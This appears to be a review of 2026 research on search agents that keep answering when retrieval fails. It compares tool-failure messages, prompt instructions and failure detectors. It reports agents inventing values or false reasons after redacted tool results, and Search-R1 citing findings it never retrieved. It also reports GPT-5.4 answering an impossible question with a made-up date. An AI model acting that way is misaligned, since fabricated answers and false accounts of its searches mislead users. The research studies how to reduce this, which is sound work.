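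Models caught a defect most often when it came in the last step. GPT-5.4 scored 38.5% on those questions, 16.7% when the defect came first and 7.8% when it came in the middle. Later steps seem to lead the agent to continue past one it can't complete. Among the types of defect, all ten models did best on false assumptions, which a retrieved passage can contradict directly, and worst on missing details, where they scored 1.2–11.6%.

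Agents sometimes continued even after finding clear evidence that a question had no answer. GPT-5.4 was asked for the release date of the first number-one pop hit by the scientist who wrote the *Principia Mathematica*. Its first search returned enough information to show that Isaac Newton had no pop hits, but it generated another 15,248 tokens and then answered with the release date of "Magic" by Olivia Newton-John.

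When the models declined, they gave the right reason 84.7–98.4% of the time, much more often than in RefusalBench, so their main weakness was in deciding to decline rather than in explaining why. A manual check accepted only 80 of 89 questions, which suggests that some of the questions are flawed, but too few to explain such low scores.

Agents may keep searching because they use search mainly to confirm their own guesses. *LiveBrowseComp* traced the source of each query and found that, for every model examined, more than half the queries started from something the model had produced itself rather than something it had retrieved. The study also removed all documents that supported the answers to a set of hard research questions. With four attempts per question, six models answered an average of 26.1% correctly without searching, but only 6.2% when they searched the remaining documents. That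 score counts only correct answers, so it doesn't show how many of the lost answers became refusals, the desired outcome for a context-only system, and how many became errors.

### Telling the agent that a search has failed

An ordinary search tool doesn't indicate when its results lack the answer, so the agent has to detect the failure itself. An experiment with other kinds of tool shows how much an explicit signal could help. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash on looking up values, such as an account balance, with tools that always failed. When the tool returned an error status, the model never invented a value or gave a false reason for declining. When the tool reported success but returned a redacted value, the model did one or the other in 45.3% of cases.

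The rate across all types of failure was 14.1%, and it fell to 0.87% when the prompt required the model to write "retrieval_status: OK" or "retrieval_status: FAILED" before answering. Because every lookup in the test failed, the result doesn't show whether writing this line also makes a model reject good data. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) found a similar pattern. Agents invented answers in up to 38% of runs when they received partial data, but mostly gave honest reports when they were denied access outright.

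In *Search Engines Never Say No*, Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran (2026) applied the idea to document search, using 557 questions from two public datasets, Natural Questions (NQ) and HotpotQA, and a collection of 21 million Wikipedia passages. Agents received each question twice, once with the full collection and once without the articles that support the answer. In the second case, the search tool also removed any other passage that contained the answer's wording and replaced it with the next-best result, so that a shorter list wouldn't reveal that passages were missing. Agents could search up to eight times and then had to give a final answer, which could be "unknown".

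To test the agents separately from any detector, the researchers first used a tool that returned a "nothing reliable found" message for the questions they knew had lost their evidence. They compared this with a system prompt instruction to answer "unknown" if the search results didn't support an answer. The table shows how often agents declined the unanswerable questions, averaged over both datasets.

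| Agents | Ordinary search | System-prompt instruction | Explanatory message from the tool |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B and Claude Haiku 4.5 | 24.4% | 32.3% | 83.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 | 1.4% | 17.3% | 3.2% |
| Search-R1 | 0% | Not tested | Under 1% |

The message cut the first group's share of wrong answers from 64.5% to 10.5%. Claude Haiku 4.5 improved less than the Qwen models, and on NQ it still declined only 34.2% of the unanswerable questions. Accuracy on answerable questions stayed the same only because this tool never sent the message for them.

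Search-R1 is an existing 7-billion-parameter model trained to search, with a reward only for correct answers. When it got the message that a search had found nothing, it searched more and then answered anyway. For 72% of its wrong answers, its reasoning included a supposed finding that it had never retrieved. After four such messages in a row, it wrote, "I found out that the father of Laertes is Polonius." That is true in *Hamlet*, but the model can only have learned it in training. Training that also rewards declining, such as AWA-RL, is a more direct remedy for this kind of agent than a better message.

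### How to word the message

Chandradevan and colleagues compared five versions of the tool's reply. The middle column shows the average for the three agents that responded well, and the last column shows Claude Haiku 4.5 alone.

| What the tool returns | Declined, three agents | Declined, Haiku 4.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary passages | 24.4% | 28.2% |
| The passages, with a warning that they may be irrelevant | 29.2% | 29.4% |
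| An empty list | 79.4% | 48.5% |
| Only the code "NULL_RESULT" | 79.5% | 49.7% |
| The code and an explanation: "No reliable results were found for this query", and the index may lack the information | 83.7% | 57.3% |
| The same, with a suggestion to try another query or answer "unknown" | 92.5% | 80.7% |

The warning did little because the misleading passages were still there. With ordinary search, the agents copied words from an irrelevant passage in 65% of their wrong answers to unanswerable questions. Withholding the passages removes that source of error, which probably explains why even an empty list worked much better than the warning.

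The suggestion to try another query or answer "unknown" helped Haiku most, and both are sensible next steps after a failed search. But on the unanswerable questions in this test, another query could never succeed because the tool withheld the results of every search. The comparison therefore doesn't show which wording best encourages an agent to retry after a poor first query.

### When agents answer from memory

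Despite the message, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 mostly answered from what they had learned in training. With the explanatory message, 39% of their replies to the unanswerable questions were correct, 43% were wrong and 3% declined. In most of the remaining cases, mainly Sonnet's, the agent gave no final answer. Slightly fewer than half of their answers were therefore correct, though the true share may be somewhat higher because the scoring compares wording and can mark a correct answer as wrong.

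Whether these answers are failures depends on the policy. A context-only system should have declined all of them, including the correct ones. If the system may use its memory, giving these answers is worthwhile overall only if a wrong answer does less than about 0.9 times as much harm as a correct answer does good. Under a labelled-answer policy, the agent must also tell the user that the search found no support. The study scored only the short final answer, so it doesn't show how often the agents told the user this.

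The researchers' basic prompt told agents to answer "using the search tool", which doesn't clearly forbid the use of memory. The added system-prompt instruction does, and it had an awkward effect on these two agents:

| Outcome on unanswerable questions | Ordinary search | With the system-prompt instruction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Declined | 1.4% | 17.3% |
| Correct from memory | 36.6% | 27.0% |
| Wrong | 46.3% | 41.2% |

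The instruction reduced correct answers by about ten percentage points and wrong answers by about five. Both changes are improvements under a context-only policy, but if the policy allows answers from memory, the instruction made the agents worse because they lost more correct answers than wrong ones. The effect was clearest for Opus 5.5 on NQ, where correct answers fell from 41.6% to 22.2% and wrong answers only from 52.9% to 50.6%.

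All the questions were about public facts on Wikipedia. A team that uses one of these models on a private handbook should put the context-only rule in the system prompt, and will probably still need to check the answers.

### Detecting a failed search

A real search tool isn't told which questions have lost their evidence, so something has to detect it. Chandradevan and colleagues tried several detectors:

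- **Search scores.** A small statistical model looks at the keyword-search scores of the results, such as the size of the top score and the gaps below it.
- **Reranker.** The tool reports a failed search if the reranker gives even the best passage too low a score. The researchers set one cut-off to allow false alarms on 5% of answerable questions in a separate sample and another to allow 10%.
- **Model judge.** A language model removes every passage that couldn't support an answer or a step towards one, and the tool reports a failed search if none are left.

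The results below are for Qwen3-8B, with NQ first and HotpotQA second. Recall is the share of unanswerable questions for which the tool reported at least one failed search. A false refusal occurs when the tool reports at least one failed search for an answerable question.

| Detector | Recall | False refusals | Unanswerable questions declined |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 15.2% / 12.3% |
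| Search scores | 16.0% / 37.0% | 5.4% / 7.0% | 25.7% / 25.7% |
| Reranker, 5% cut-off | 25.7% / 39.3% | 4.3% / 6.0% | 29.2% / 32.0% |
| Reranker, 10% cut-off | 46.3% / 61.0% | 8.2% / 11.3% | 45.1% / 45.0% |
| Model judge | 61.1% / 71.0% | 28.4% / 34.3% | 53.7% / 57.0% |
| Perfect detector | 100% / 100% | 0% / 0% | 90.7% / 97.3% |

None of the real detectors came close to the perfect one. The model judge found the most gaps, but it also reported a failed search on about three in ten answerable questions. Even the reranker with the 10% cut-off would raise mostly false alarms in normal use. If 5 of every 100 questions were unanswerable, it would flag about three of them and about nine answerable ones.

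A false refusal doesn't always lose a correct answer, since the agent can search again or might have answered wrongly anyway. With the model judge, Qwen3-8B's accuracy on answerable questions fell by only about one percentage point. On HotpotQA, however, accuracy fell from 32.0% to 24.0% for Qwen3-32B and from 54.0% to 45.3% for Haiku.

The researchers conclude that the detector is the weak point for agents that respond to the message. Their results support this for Qwen3-8B, whose refusals rose steadily with recall, but less well for Haiku. With the 10% reranker, the tool reported at least one failed search on 85.0% of Haiku's unanswerable HotpotQA questions, yet Haiku declined only 45.0% of them, compared with 40.7% under ordinary search. Haiku searched about six times per question, so it probably found something to answer from in the searches that the detector missed. A detector that judges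 one search at a time therefore suits an agent that searches many times poorly. Checking all the passages gathered so far against the original question might work better.

The cut-offs also need resetting for each agent. The researchers chose them using Qwen3-8B's queries and limited the search-score detector to 5% false refusals. When Haiku wrote the queries, the same detector's false refusal rate was 13.6% on answerable NQ questions and 12.3% on answerable HotpotQA questions.
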